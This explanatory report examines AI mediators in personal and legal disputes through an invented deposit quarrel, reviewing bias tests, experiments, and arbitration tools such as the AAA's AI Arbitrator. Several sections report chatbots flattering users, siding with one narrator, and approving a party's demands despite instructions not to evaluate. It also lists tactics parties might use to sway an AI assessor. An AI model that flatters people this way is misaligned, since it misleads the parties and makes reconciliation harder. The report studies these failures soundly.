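The other members of the group were copies of the same model, so we can't assume that three human friends would have the same influence. But the results suggest tactics that parties might try. If the AI thinks €500 is fair, Ben might do better by arguing for €600 than for €900. He could also tell the AI it agreed with him yesterday, or invite his friends into the chat. These tactics would have less effect if the AI based its assessment on one agreed statement from each party and ignored the rest of the conversation.

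### What can reduce the bias

Neutral labels are the simplest remedy, but they work much better when the model has both accounts. Cheng and colleagues rewrote a single narrator's story in the third person, which doesn't restore what the narrator left out. The share of disputes in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and for a large Llama model it rose from 67% to 68%. Christian and Mazor's letter labels removed a clearer source of bias, because the copy of the model had already read both accounts in full.

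The service should also swap the order of the accounts, since a model may favour whichever it reads first. For example, it might put Ben's chance of recovering his €900 at 70% when his account comes first and at 50% when Ana's does. Averaging the two to 60% removes the advantage of going first, but the order alone has changed Ben's expected award by €180, nearly as much as the €200 the two of them would save by avoiding a trial. If the service reports only "60%", Ana and Ben will think the estimate is much more reliable than it is. It should show them both figures or give no estimate.

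The service could ask for a verdict four times, with both orders and both ways of assigning the letters, and answer only if all four results agree. Abstaining helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the invented set of 100 disputes, a model that answered every time was wrong in 35% of its answers. If it abstained in the 30 disputes where it had backed both narrators, it would still be wrong in 20 of the other 70, or 29%, because abstaining can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

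An AI that abstains when its verdict changes with the order of the accounts withholds an opinion in the cases where the parties may want one most. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the verdicts that changed were mostly about ambiguous conflicts, which are often the ones people can't settle alone. When the AI abstains, it should tell the parties why. Saying instead that both have a fair point would risk false balance.

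Developers can also try to train sycophancy out of a model. Cheng and colleagues trained models towards particular values. Training towards responsibility worked best, and the resulting model cleared both sides in 23% of disputes, but they could test this only with yes-or-no answers. Other kinds of training made the tone less flattering, but the models still readily accepted the user's description of events. A developer who measures only how warm the responses sound could miss this bias, which matters more in a dispute.

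None of these remedies would reveal a preference for tenants, claimants or people who write well, because changing the letters and the order does not affect such a preference. To find it, a tester has to vary those features too, for example by rewriting Ben's account in Ana's style and hers in his. For predictions of court results, the tester can also compare the AI's estimates with judges' decisions in cases that were not in its training data. If the AI gives the claimant a 55% chance in each of 200 such cases and its estimates are accurate, about 110 of the claimants will have won.

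## Experiments with AI mediators

An AI could pass every side-swap test and still be a bad mediator, because it also has to keep two angry people talking. Researchers have only begun to test whether AI can do this with people. Their experiments are small, and a language model often plays at least one of the parties. None seems to compare an AI mediator that evaluates with one that only facilitates.

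### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, which James Hale and Jonathan Gratch published in September 2026, comes closest to a proper trial. In its simulated dispute, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a negative review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

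All 164 participants played the seller, while OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. The human mediators were untrained people recruited through a website for paid online studies. The AI mediator used two models. GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. Once the buyer and seller had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they had said mattered most to them, but they got no bonus if the talks failed.

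| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 (47%) |
| None | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Human | 50 | 29 (58%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). With groups this small, the results are compatible with the AI causing anywhere from about 30 percentage points fewer impasses than the human mediators to about 8 points more. Researchers would need roughly 340 disputes in each group to reliably detect a gap of the observed size, so we can't yet say whether an AI mediator helps people settle.

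The effect on emotion is clearer. GPT-4.1 scored how much anger, fear and sadness the seller expressed just before and just after each mediator's message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages, while joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly after the human mediators' messages.

Mediators tend to step in at heated moments, and people often calm down after those anyway. Hale and Gratch allowed for this by having GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly after those points, so the AI's messages probably caused some of the calming. The emotion scores are less convincing, because they matched human ratings moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

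The AI stepped in slightly more often than the human mediators (7.1 times per dispute against 6.2), but it wrote very different messages. Mediators could speak after every message from the buyer or the seller, and the AI used 38% of these chances to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7% for the humans. One human mediator wrote that both sides would have to make some compromises. The AI tended to propose complete packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it and both sides updated their reviews.

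These suggestions may have led to better deals. Hale and Gratch gave each side points for getting what it had said it wanted. When the two sides had very different priorities, and so more to trade, they scored more points in total with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). They scored zero if they walked away, so a higher total could reflect better deals, more frequent deals, or both.

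### Proposing a trade is not saying who is right

Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally tend towards evaluative mediation because they propose solutions. This fits Riskin's use of "evaluative", since his evaluative mediator also recommends terms. But an AI can propose a trade without judging the dispute, so the word could mislead readers here.

In the experiment, the buyer gave 57 out of 100 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping the negative review online. The average seller gave about 39 to avoiding a refund, 30 to getting the buyer's review removed and 16 to keeping their own. If the seller pays half the refund and both reviews stay up, the buyer scores 42.5 and the seller 35.5. If the seller pays in full, the buyer's review comes down and the seller's stays up, the buyer scores 57 and the seller 46. Both do better under the second deal, and nobody has to decide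 whether the listing was misleading. Similarly, a mediator could suggest that Ben repair the table in return for a larger refund without taking a view on June's rent.

A proposed trade can still carry an implicit evaluation. In both AI messages that Hale and Gratch print, the buyer would pay to mail the jersey back. That is reasonable if the buyer misread the listing, but not if the seller sent the wrong jersey. The mediators' instructions also listed "unreasonable demands" as a reason to step in, which a mediator can't follow without assessing the parties' demands. The AI also asked the parties to back up their claims more often than the human mediators did, which is close to reality testing.

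It is also unclear how much the AI's behaviour depended on its instructions. Both the human and AI mediators knew the parties' priorities and had instructions to help find agreements that were good for both sides. The humans could also earn a bonus of up to $3 for finding such agreements, so the instructions don't explain why the AI proposed so many more trades than the humans did. But an AI with different instructions might propose far fewer.

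The human mediators were novices, so we can't conclude much from the comparison about professionals, who might well propose more than the novices did. The AI buyer is a bigger limitation. Hale and Gratch chose one because they wanted disputes that needed a mediator, and about half ended in impasse, compared with about one in five in the collection of simulated disputes from which they took the scenario. We don't know whether a person who felt cheated would have responded to the AI mediator's packages as GPT-4o did.

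### Tests with no one at the table

Earlier tests measured only whether a model could write what a good mediator would write. In 2024, researchers wrote 50 dispute scenarios and had judges compare responses from language models and human annotators without knowing which were which. The judges rated the model's choice of intervention type as equal to or better than the human's in 62% of cases, and its message as equal or better in 84%.

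Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, had a GPT model read transcripts of simulated disputes and decide when it would have intervened. It opted to intervene more often when the parties were frustrated and when the talks later failed. People who compared its messages with those of novice mediators thought the model's were better timed, better justified and more likely to lead to a resolution. In a later study by the same group, human mediators got better results when their behaviour was closer to what a model would have suggested. This is encouraging, though perhaps the good mediators and the model were both responding to disputes that were easier to read.

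Messages that look good to a bystander might still annoy the person who receives them. Some researchers have tried to address this by simulating the parties as well. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) took 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and ran more than 14,000 mediations in which language models played every role. The mediator reads the facts, proposes a solution with its legal basis, discusses it with the parties for up to five rounds and then issues a final version. A mediation succeeds if every party accepts.

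With no special instructions, 82% succeeded. When the researchers told one party to compete, the rate fell to 29%, and when they told all of them to, it fell to 11%. This is hardly a discovery, because a model told to put its own interests first will naturally turn down compromises. Two other results are more interesting:

- When all the parties had instructions to put others first, 97% of mediations succeeded, but the parties were slightly less satisfied than with no instructions. The models could evidently accept a settlement they didn't like.
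- When the researchers rewrote the disputes so that someone's misconduct was a cause, only 36% succeeded. With an outside cause, such as a natural disaster, 68% did. Settling seems to be harder when somebody is to blame, at least among models that have learned from human writing.

Chen and colleagues also had legal experts reconstruct how 20 of the disputes might have gone and compare these versions with the simulations. The experts preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in ten cases and the human version in two. The simulations therefore look realistic to lawyers, but they may not predict how a real tenant would react to a proposal. The mediator's legal knowledge was also patchy. It cited only about 30% of the laws that experts had listed as relevant, or 36% with a legal search tool.

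These simulations can't show whether a mediator should evaluate. Chen and colleagues got worse results when they removed any one stage, but the mediator proposes a solution in two stages, before the bargaining and at the end, so removing either one still leaves a proposal.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, came closer to separating the two roles. They collected 737 hostile Reddit discussions and gave twelve models two tasks. In *judgment*, the model identifies unfair claims and the points where the argument escalated. In *steering*, it writes a message to calm people down. Other models graded the results, and all twelve averaged between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10. Models that did well at one task generally did well at the other.

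The researchers then inserted a model's judgment or its steering message into a discussion and had another model predict how the users would reply. The predicted replies were less toxic but almost as argumentative as before. The published results combine the two kinds of message into one set of figures for each model, so they don't show whether people take a calming message better than a judgment. Li and colleagues also found that the models' messages were much longer than those written by human mediators and used a wider vocabulary. That could be a disadvantage for someone like Ben the cook, who reads the local language slowly.

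### Preparing one party in private

Mediators often talk to each party alone before the first meeting, to find out what they want and help them prepare. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for an imagined dispute with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Neither kind of mediator heard from the other roommates.

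Both groups ended up trusting the mediator more and feeling more confident that everyone could get a good result. The AI was better at guessing how students would rate their own preferences and feelings. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and some students found it "too positive". After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a human mediator rated them as less important (by 0.36). The groups were small, so this difference is only suggestive, but a mediator makes a meeting harder if it leaves people more attached to their demands beforehand.

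The AI had been instructed to ask questions and not to suggest outcomes, which is a fairly strict form of facilitative mediation. Yet when a student said they didn't want to dust or vacuum, the AI called that "reasonable as a preference", a small evaluation of one party's terms made after hearing only one side. An instruction not to propose solutions evidently doesn't stop a model from approving of what a party tells it.

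In a second study with 22 other students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. They also told it to do some reality testing by asking students how likely their hopes were to succeed and what they would do otherwise. They gave stricter rules against empty praise to the separate copy of the model that checked each message before the student saw it. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the AI no longer rose significantly.

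Bergen and Kraus think there may be a trade-off between affirming people less and winning their trust, but their figures don't settle this. Trust still rose by 0.41 points, compared with 0.67 in the first study, and that difference means very little in samples of about twenty. The students never went on to negotiate, so nobody knows which preparation would have helped them more.

### What a one-sided verdict does to people

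Many people now use an ordinary chatbot, with no instructions to mediate, to prepare for a difficult conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a chatbot's approval in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves as a narrator whom Reddit readers had blamed in a quarrel, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, each person discussed a real conflict from their own life over eight rounds of live chat with a model set up either to endorse their actions or not to. Afterwards, people rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

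| Experiment | People | Felt more in the right | Less willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The figures compare people whose AI took their side with people whose AI didn't. In the live chat, the 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

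Every group received advice, so we can't tell how much the flattering reply reduced people's willingness to apologise and how much the other reply increased it. In the first two experiments, the other reply was a critical verdict. The results may therefore partly support evaluation, because an AI that tells Ben he treated Ana badly might make him more willing to apologise. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

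Neither a neutral tone nor the knowledge that an AI had written the reply made much difference. But in the second experiment, the flattering reply had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. Cheng and colleagues tested advisers, not mediators, but the finding may apply to mediation too. A mediator is supposed to be neutral, so if it tells Ben in caucus that his anger is justified, he may take this more seriously than he would from a friend.

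An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), suggests one reason for the effect. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the other replies did. People still rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model that wrote them more.

*ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a tool for couples, includes a survey of young adults in relationships. Of those who had turned to AI after a conflict with their partner, 59% had used it to analyse what had happened and 56% to work out what their partner was thinking or doing. *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (bdnews24.com, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Independent, cites a psychotherapist who had seen a sharp rise over six months in clients who brought up AI when discussing their relationships.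 Another practitioner, Steven Buchwald, warned that asking an AI who is right can reassure people briefly while making it harder to reconcile. Others said that quoting a chatbot in an argument makes it two against one.

These impressions come from people who mostly see couples in trouble, and partners who got good advice from a chatbot may never need a therapist. But the impressions fit the experiments. Buchwald suggests asking the AI what one might be missing, which turns a request for a verdict into something like reality testing.

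### Ten couples and no verdict

One person told Zhang and colleagues that if both partners consult their own chatbots, the result can be "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other". The researchers designed ASIDE to bring the two people back together. It replays an old argument from a couple's text messages as a cartoon. A thought bubble above each character shows the AI's guess about what that person was feeling. Each partner first corrects the guesses about themselves, then separately corrects those about the other. They watch the replay together and see what the other wrote only after both have finished. In one example, a partner who had felt vulnerable discovers that the other had read the same message as an attempt to hurt.

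The AI never says who was right. It leaves the original messages unchanged, so the couple can't dispute the wording of a message, even if they disagree about what it meant.

Ten couples who lived in China or spoke Chinese, most of them in their early twenties, each used the system for about an hour on a real argument at least a week old. The researchers excluded relationships with violence or severe distress. Afterwards, people felt more concern for others and were more confident that they understood their partner, with the median score rising from 4.17 to 5.33 out of 7. Scores for considering other people's perspectives also rose, but not significantly. In interviews, people from nine of the ten couples described watching the argument from the outside. One man said that seeing a cute character say such harsh words made him think about how he talked.

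The study had no comparison group, so spending an hour on the relationship might have produced the improvement even without an AI. It also measured how confident people felt about their partner's thoughts, but not whether they were correct. People accepted unchanged 69% of the AI's guesses about their partner and 65% of its guesses about themselves, although they knew much less about their partner's feelings than their own. The guesses may have been good, or people may have let the AI decide what their partner had felt. One participant thought the guesses made the argument sound harsher than it had been, which suggests that an AI can influence how two people remember a quarrel even if it gives no verdict.

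### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned an AI mediator to evaluate or only to facilitate. The existing studies each lack something that such an experiment would need:

| Study | Who was in the dispute | Real conflict? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Gratch | One person and one AI | No | AI, human or no mediator |
| Bergen and Kraus | One person, with imagined roommates | No | AI or human mediator, then new instructions |
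| Chen and colleagues | Only AIs | Based on real cases | Parties' behaviour, causes of the dispute, legal search |
| Cheng and colleagues | One person, with the other absent | In one of three experiments | Approval or no approval |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two people | Yes | Nothing, only before and after |

Wissler's doubt about human mediators following a script would not apply to an AI, because the same model could handle every dispute, with one paragraph of its instructions changed, and still respond to what people say. Bringing real opponents together for such a test is also feasible. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), researchers paired people from two groups in conflict, randomly assigned each pair a human or an automated mediator, and had the pair build a story together by taking turns choosing characters, objects and phrases.

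A good trial would recruit pairs like Ana and Ben, who disagree about a modest sum and have both agreed to try mediation. It would randomly give each pair one of three versions of the same AI:

1. The first asks questions, including reality-testing questions, and helps the parties find their own terms.
2. The second does the same, but also predicts the court result, in the same words to both, once each party has answered the other's account.
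3. The third does the same as the first, but at that point recommends a settlement instead of predicting a result.

The AI should tell people at the start whether it will evaluate who is right. Kovach and Love expect people to argue when they know an opinion is coming, and the trial would miss this if the AI didn't tell them. The researchers should also count every pair in its original group, including those who walk out, because the people an evaluation drives away matter as much as those it persuades.

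Someone would have to check that the first version doesn't evaluate. Bergen and Kraus's AI approved of people's preferences despite its instructions, and the AI in the jersey dispute kept proposing packages. Readers who don't know which version produced each transcript could mark every stated or implicit evaluation.

Besides counting settlements, the researchers could ask experienced judges to read the same documents and say what they would have awarded. If the judges would have given Ben €600, and similar pairs settle at €450 without a prediction and €580 with one, the prediction has moved settlements closer to what people are legally owed. The researchers should also ask each party privately how fair they found the process, and report separately the answers of those who were disappointed by the prediction. After six months, they could check who had paid and who had gone back to court.

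To detect a rise in settlements from 50% to 60%, the trial would need nearly 400 disputes for each version, or almost 1,200 in all. This is about seven times the size of the jersey experiment, but a busy small claims service might manage it. Testing verdicts on fault would need a separate trial, among people who have asked for a verdict and whose quarrel isn't mainly about money.

Researchers could deliberately give people a bad prediction in a role-play where everyone learns the truth afterwards, though it would be wrong to do this to real parties. They could reuse the Texas motorcycle case from Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments, in which a judge had made a real award. The AI would give some pairs an accurate estimate of the award and others an estimate a third too high or too low. If pairs settled near the wrong figure as readily as near the right one, that would be strong evidence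 that they were following the AI without checking it.

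## Ways to offer an evaluation without taking over the mediation

Ana and Ben may both want to know what a judge would do about the €900 deposit and still want to settle the matter themselves. Lawyers and courts have developed several procedures for this. Most either have someone other than the mediator give the evaluation or delay it until the talks have stalled.

| Procedure | Who asks for it | Who hears the judgment | What a party loses by refusing the result |
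|---|---|---|---|
| Early neutral evaluation | Both parties, or a court | Both | Nothing directly, and the case goes on |
| Mediator's proposal | The mediator suggests it and both parties agree | Both see the terms, but only the mediator sees their answers | That deal, and usually the rest of the mediation |
| Mediation followed by arbitration | Both, before the mediation starts | Both, if they fail to settle | Nobody can refuse, because the decision is binding |
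| Arbitration with an AI-drafted decision | Both | Both see the final decision, but not the draft | Nobody can refuse |
| AI-simulated decision | One party | That party | Nothing |

### Early neutral evaluation

Early neutral evaluation may take place soon after someone files a lawsuit. According to JD Supra's *Early Neutral Evaluation*, an expert, usually a lawyer, reads what each side has written or meets them in person. The expert then points out the strengths and weaknesses of each case and estimates how a trial would end. If the parties go on to mediation, the mediator can ask them what they make of the estimate without having to defend it as her own, and a party who is furious with the evaluator can still trust her.

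Rosenberg and Folberg (1994) studied early neutral evaluation in civil cases. According to Wissler's summary, they found that lawyers were more satisfied with the session when the evaluator gave a view on the merits, put a value on the case, suggested a dollar figure for settlement or predicted a specific verdict.

These were lawyers, though, and their clients may have felt differently. It is also unclear whether the procedure saves time. *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation* studied programmes in six American federal courts and found no strong statistical evidence that either process, as those courts ran it, changed how long cases took.

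Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* describes a newer, related procedure called SCC Express, offered by the SCC, a Swedish arbitration institute. Both parties have to agree to use it. The institute appoints a neutral expert by the criteria it uses for arbitrators, and either party can challenge the expert for bias. The expert delivers a reasoned assessment within 21 days, and the findings are binding only if both parties agree to that.

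Ana and Ben could use the same arrangement, in which both ask for an evaluation, submit their side and read the same reasons. They probably wouldn't hire an expert for a €900 dispute, but a second AI, separate from the mediator, might evaluate it for almost nothing. The service would still have to test that AI's estimates against real decisions about deposits.

### The mediator's proposal

A mediator who makes a *mediator's proposal* does recommend terms, but only after the parties are stuck and have agreed to hear a recommendation. The SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *Mediator's Proposals* (2022), a tip sheet for mediators at a federal court in New York, gives roughly these steps:

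1. The mediator first tries everything else that might get the parties moving.
2. She explains the process and asks for objections. A party might object because they have already gone as far as they can, or because a proposal might entrench the dispute.
3. If nobody objects, she gives both sides the same terms.
4. Each side tells her in confidence whether it accepts.
5. If both accept, they have a deal. If not, she tells them only that there is no deal, and the mediation normally ends.

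The committee wants mediators to make clear that the figure is a reasoned guess at what the case might settle for now, not what it is worth. Martin Quinn, writing for JAMS (2014), reports that a mediator may tell the parties her number has "nothing to do with Truth and Justice". The retired judge Marcus notes in *Just what exactly is a mediator's proposal* that other mediators do propose what they think the case is worth. The parties need to know which kind of figure they are getting, and the committee warns that even experienced lawyers may tell a client only that the mediator thinks they should settle for a certain sum.

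In a dispute between two people, the secrecy works in only one direction, although people often describe the process as "double-blind". Suppose Ben accepts and Ana refuses. Both hear that there is no deal. Ben knows his own answer, so he can tell that Ana refused, but Ana can't tell whether Ben accepted. Alexander (2023) points this out in *Mediator settlement proposals*, and adds that learning of the refusal will probably make the accepting party think again about whether a settlement is possible. The procedure still hides Ben's willingness to take less, which is what he would most want to keep from Ana.

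This protection helps because people dislike conceding first. They also tend to reject an offer just because the other side made it, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. Quinn thinks this tendency weakens considerably when a neutral person proposes the same terms. He also observes that a company's representative can tell the office that the mediator made them do it.

The drawback is that people start bargaining to influence the proposal. They expect it to land near the middle of the last two offers, so each has a reason to stop conceding once a proposal seems likely. Alexander warns that this can cause the impasse the proposal is supposed to break. Quinn says experienced lawyers now deliberately leave room for the proposal, and that cases that would probably have settled through negotiation alone reach an impasse instead. Some of Alexander's colleagues call the proposal "the exact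 point in time where the mediator ran out of skills".

### Four hundred cases, one mediator

In *Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015), Daniel Klerman, a law professor, analysed Lisa Klerman's notes on more than 400 employment disputes she had mediated. Over 94% of the cases settled. She made a mediator's proposal in almost 90% of them, and when she did, more than 99% settled.

Ware (2015), in *Private Caucuses with Mediators*, quotes a mediator's account of her typical day. The lawyers sent her written summaries beforehand. She first discussed the facts and the law with each side in private, including the weaknesses of its case, and several hours could pass before anyone mentioned a settlement figure. If the talks stalled towards the end of the day, she proposed the figure she thought both sides were most likely to accept. By then she had done a good deal of evaluating, and she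 had litigated employment cases herself, so her views carried weight. We can't tell how well her proposals would have worked without those hours of preparation.

The figures imply that only about half of the remaining cases settled, but this comparison probably overstates the proposal's effect. She made no proposal when the parties were very far apart, and those cases were unlikely to settle whatever she did. Lawyers who had come to expect a proposal may also have saved their last concession for it, in which case some of the 99% would have settled without one, a few hours earlier.

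The Klermans acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other mediators, and that bias is possible because the mediator is one of the authors. Every party also had a lawyer. A proposal based on what both sides are most likely to accept will tend to preserve any advantage one side already has. On average, the cases settled much closer to the defendant's first offer than to the claimant's. That may only mean that claimants open with unrealistic demands, but if the result were unfair, looking for a figure both sides would accept would not correct it.

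### An AI proposes €495

Suppose an AI has mediated between Ana and Ben for an afternoon. Ben's last demand is €640, Ana's last offer is €350, and neither will move. Some mediators wouldn't make a proposal when the gap is this wide, but the AI has run out of other ideas. It privately asks each of them, in the same words, whether they want it to suggest terms, and both say yes.

The AI then sends Ana and Ben the same proposal. Ana would pay Ben €495 within fourteen days, both would drop all other claims about the flat, and neither would admit fault. These are standard terms, similar to those in the American Inns of Court's *Sample Written Mediator's Proposal Structure*. The AI should also explain that the proposal deals only with money, because Ben wanted to know whether he had treated Ana badly and a payment doesn't answer that. Both have until noon on Friday to reply, and the AI will treat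 silence as a refusal.

Whether they accept depends on what each privately expects a court to decide. As in the earlier examples, a judge would award €900 or nothing, and a trial would cost each of them €100.

| Ben's estimate of his chance | Ana's estimate of Ben's chance | Ben needs at least | Ana pays at most | Response to €495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | €620 | €370 | Both refuse |
| 67.5% | 42.5% | €507.50 | €482.50 | Both refuse, each over €12.50 |
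| 70% | 50% | €530 | €550 | Ana accepts and Ben refuses |
| 60% | 50% | €440 | €550 | Both accept |

The proposal succeeds only when their private limits overlap and pride or tactics has kept them from discovering it. It does not correct overconfidence. If Ben puts his chance at 70% and Ana puts it at 50%, €540 would suit both, but they miss that deal because the AI proposed a different figure.

The AI could have arrived at €495 in several ways, each giving a different kind of advice. The figure is halfway between the last demand and the last offer. It is also what Ben could expect on average from a court if he had a 55% chance of winning, so the AI may be predicting the outcome in court. Or the AI may have used what each of them admitted in caucus. If Ben had said he would take €440 and Ana that she would pay €550, the midpoint would again be €495.

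Basing a proposal on what both people told the AI in confidence gives the best chance that both will accept, but it can reveal what they said. If Ana knows that the AI splits the difference between their private limits, she can double the proposed €495, subtract her own limit of €550 and learn that Ben would take €440. She could then refuse and offer him €450. This calculation is easy when software follows a known formula, but a human mediator's hunch is too vague for it.

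Splitting the difference between the open offers reveals nothing new, because both people already know them, but it rewards stubbornness. If Ana had stopped at €310 instead of €350, the figure would have been €20 lower, at €475. A figure based only on the shared documents also reveals nothing new and doesn't reward stubbornness, but then the AI is estimating the value of the claim and must say so. For two people without lawyers, the open offers are probably the safest basis, as long as the AI explains how it got the number and doesn't hint at a proposal while they are still making progress.

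Software can keep the replies more secret than a person can. Ana and Ben could each press a button, and a simple program could compare the answers and announce "agreement" or "no agreement". The language model would never see who pressed what, so neither of them could later get it to reveal the other's answer. A human mediator knows the answers and may act on them. Alexander suggests that after one party refuses, the mediator can ask that party what it would take to settle. But if the mediator asks only when the other side has accepted, Ana can infer from the question that Ben said yes. An AI should therefore follow up with both of them in the same way after every failure, or not at all.

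The committee advises mediators to stop after a failed proposal, because they have revealed their own view and may no longer seem neutral. A service could switch to a new copy of the AI that has no record of the €495 figure, but Ana and Ben would still remember it.

Ana still has the €900, so if Ben is the cook who needs the money this week, he may accept a figure he thinks is wrong, even though on paper they both lose the same thing by refusing. Before he answers, the AI should at least tell him how to bring a small claim and what it would cost.

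### When the mediator may later decide

In mediation followed by arbitration (*med-arb*), the parties agree at the outset that if they don't settle, someone will make a binding decision. This is usually attractive because it guarantees that the dispute will end, so Ana couldn't hold on to the deposit until Ben gave up.

In the cheapest version, the same person mediates and decides the case, since she already knows it. But she also knows what people told her in caucus. Ana's secret is that a friend paid her €450 for Ben's room in June. If Ana tells an ordinary mediator, the mediator can't use it against her. If she tells someone who may decide the case tomorrow, and that raises Ben's chance of winning from 55% to 80%, telling costs her €225 on average. She and Ben would both do better to keep their secrets and argue as if they were already in court. The mediator then never learns things that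 might have led to a better deal than a court could order.

Ben also has a complaint about fairness. If Ana tells the mediator in private that Ben was drunk when the table broke, the accusation may affect the decision even though he never heard it and can't answer it. An opinion such as "I think €495 is about right", which would only be advice from someone with no power, is also hard to ignore and close to an order when the mediator will rule on the case if Ben says no.

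Some of these problems disappear if a different person decides. Another remedy is to reverse the order, so that the arbitrator hears the case first, seals a written decision in an envelope, and then mediates. Nobody opens the envelope if the parties settle. Nothing Ben admits in the mediation can change a decision that already exists. But the parties must pay for a full hearing they may not need, and a mediator who knows the decision can hardly avoid steering them towards it.

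AI could remove both of those drawbacks. One copy of a model could write the sealed decision from the documents in minutes, and another copy that never sees the decision could mediate. The harder question is whether Ana and Ben should agree to be bound by the AI's decision.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) keeps a human in charge of that decision. Its AI Arbitrator became available in November 2025, at first only for two-party construction disputes that need no live hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA trained it on its own past awards, which are arbitrators' binding decisions.

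The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure that both parties must opt into. They submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and each party checks that the AI has understood. The AI then prepares a timeline and an account of the main issues, which the parties can comment on. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's analysis of each issue, and the AI drafts an award that the arbitrator can revise before issuing it.

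Letting the parties correct a summary before anyone judges them is a good idea that a mediator could copy. But in the AAA's process, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a quick read. An arbitrator who starts with a fluent, well-organised draft may find it hard to imagine the case any other way. The AAA could ease this worry by publishing how often its arbitrators change the draft's result.

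Before the launch, the American Arbitration Association tested the system against completed cases. *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), its slides for a United Nations meeting, gives the standard as "human parity", not perfection. That target is reasonable, although past awards show what arbitrators decided, not whether they were right.

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. A party who gains from delay has little reason to agree to a faster procedure once a dispute has begun. The AAA was already advertising cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but with no awards issued, those figures can't have come from completed live cases.

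The tool would not suit Ana and Ben anyway. The law firm Dechert reports that the AAA considers it unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, and much of their quarrel depends on what they said to each other in the kitchen. They would also need a human willing to take responsibility for the outcome. Amy Schmitz, a law professor interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that American courts would have to enforce an award that no human had signed off on. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that an apparently novel Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI.

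### When only one side sees the judgment

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to give one party a non-binding decision without a human arbitrator. The association's product page, *Resolution Simulator*, gives August as the launch month and lists commercial disputes among the tool's uses.

The AAA calls the tool "neutral by design" because it considers both sides' arguments. But one party uploads all the material, including the opponent's, and can edit the AI's summary of the issues before the AI decides. The Wolters Kluwer post assumes that people will use the tool after an arbitration has begun and the other side has filed its case, but the AAA mainly recommends using it before filing. The opponent may not have set out any arguments by then, so the user has to guess them. If Ana wrote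 Ben's side as well as her own, she would probably leave out his best point, even if she tried to be fair.

This matters less for private preparation. Ben could learn that his case is weak without Ana finding out, which protects him better than hearing it in a joint session. He would be wise to make her case as strong as he can, since only he suffers if the simulation makes his own case look better than it is.

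Correcting only one person's estimate also changes the bargaining. Say Ben's real chance of winning is 55%, but he believes it is 80% and Ana believes it is 30%. If both learn the truth, any settlement from €395 to €595 suits them both. If only Ben learns it, he will accept €395, but Ana still won't pay more than €370. They remain €25 apart, and any deal they still reach will be near the bottom of the range, because Ben, who learned the truth, has made all the concessions.

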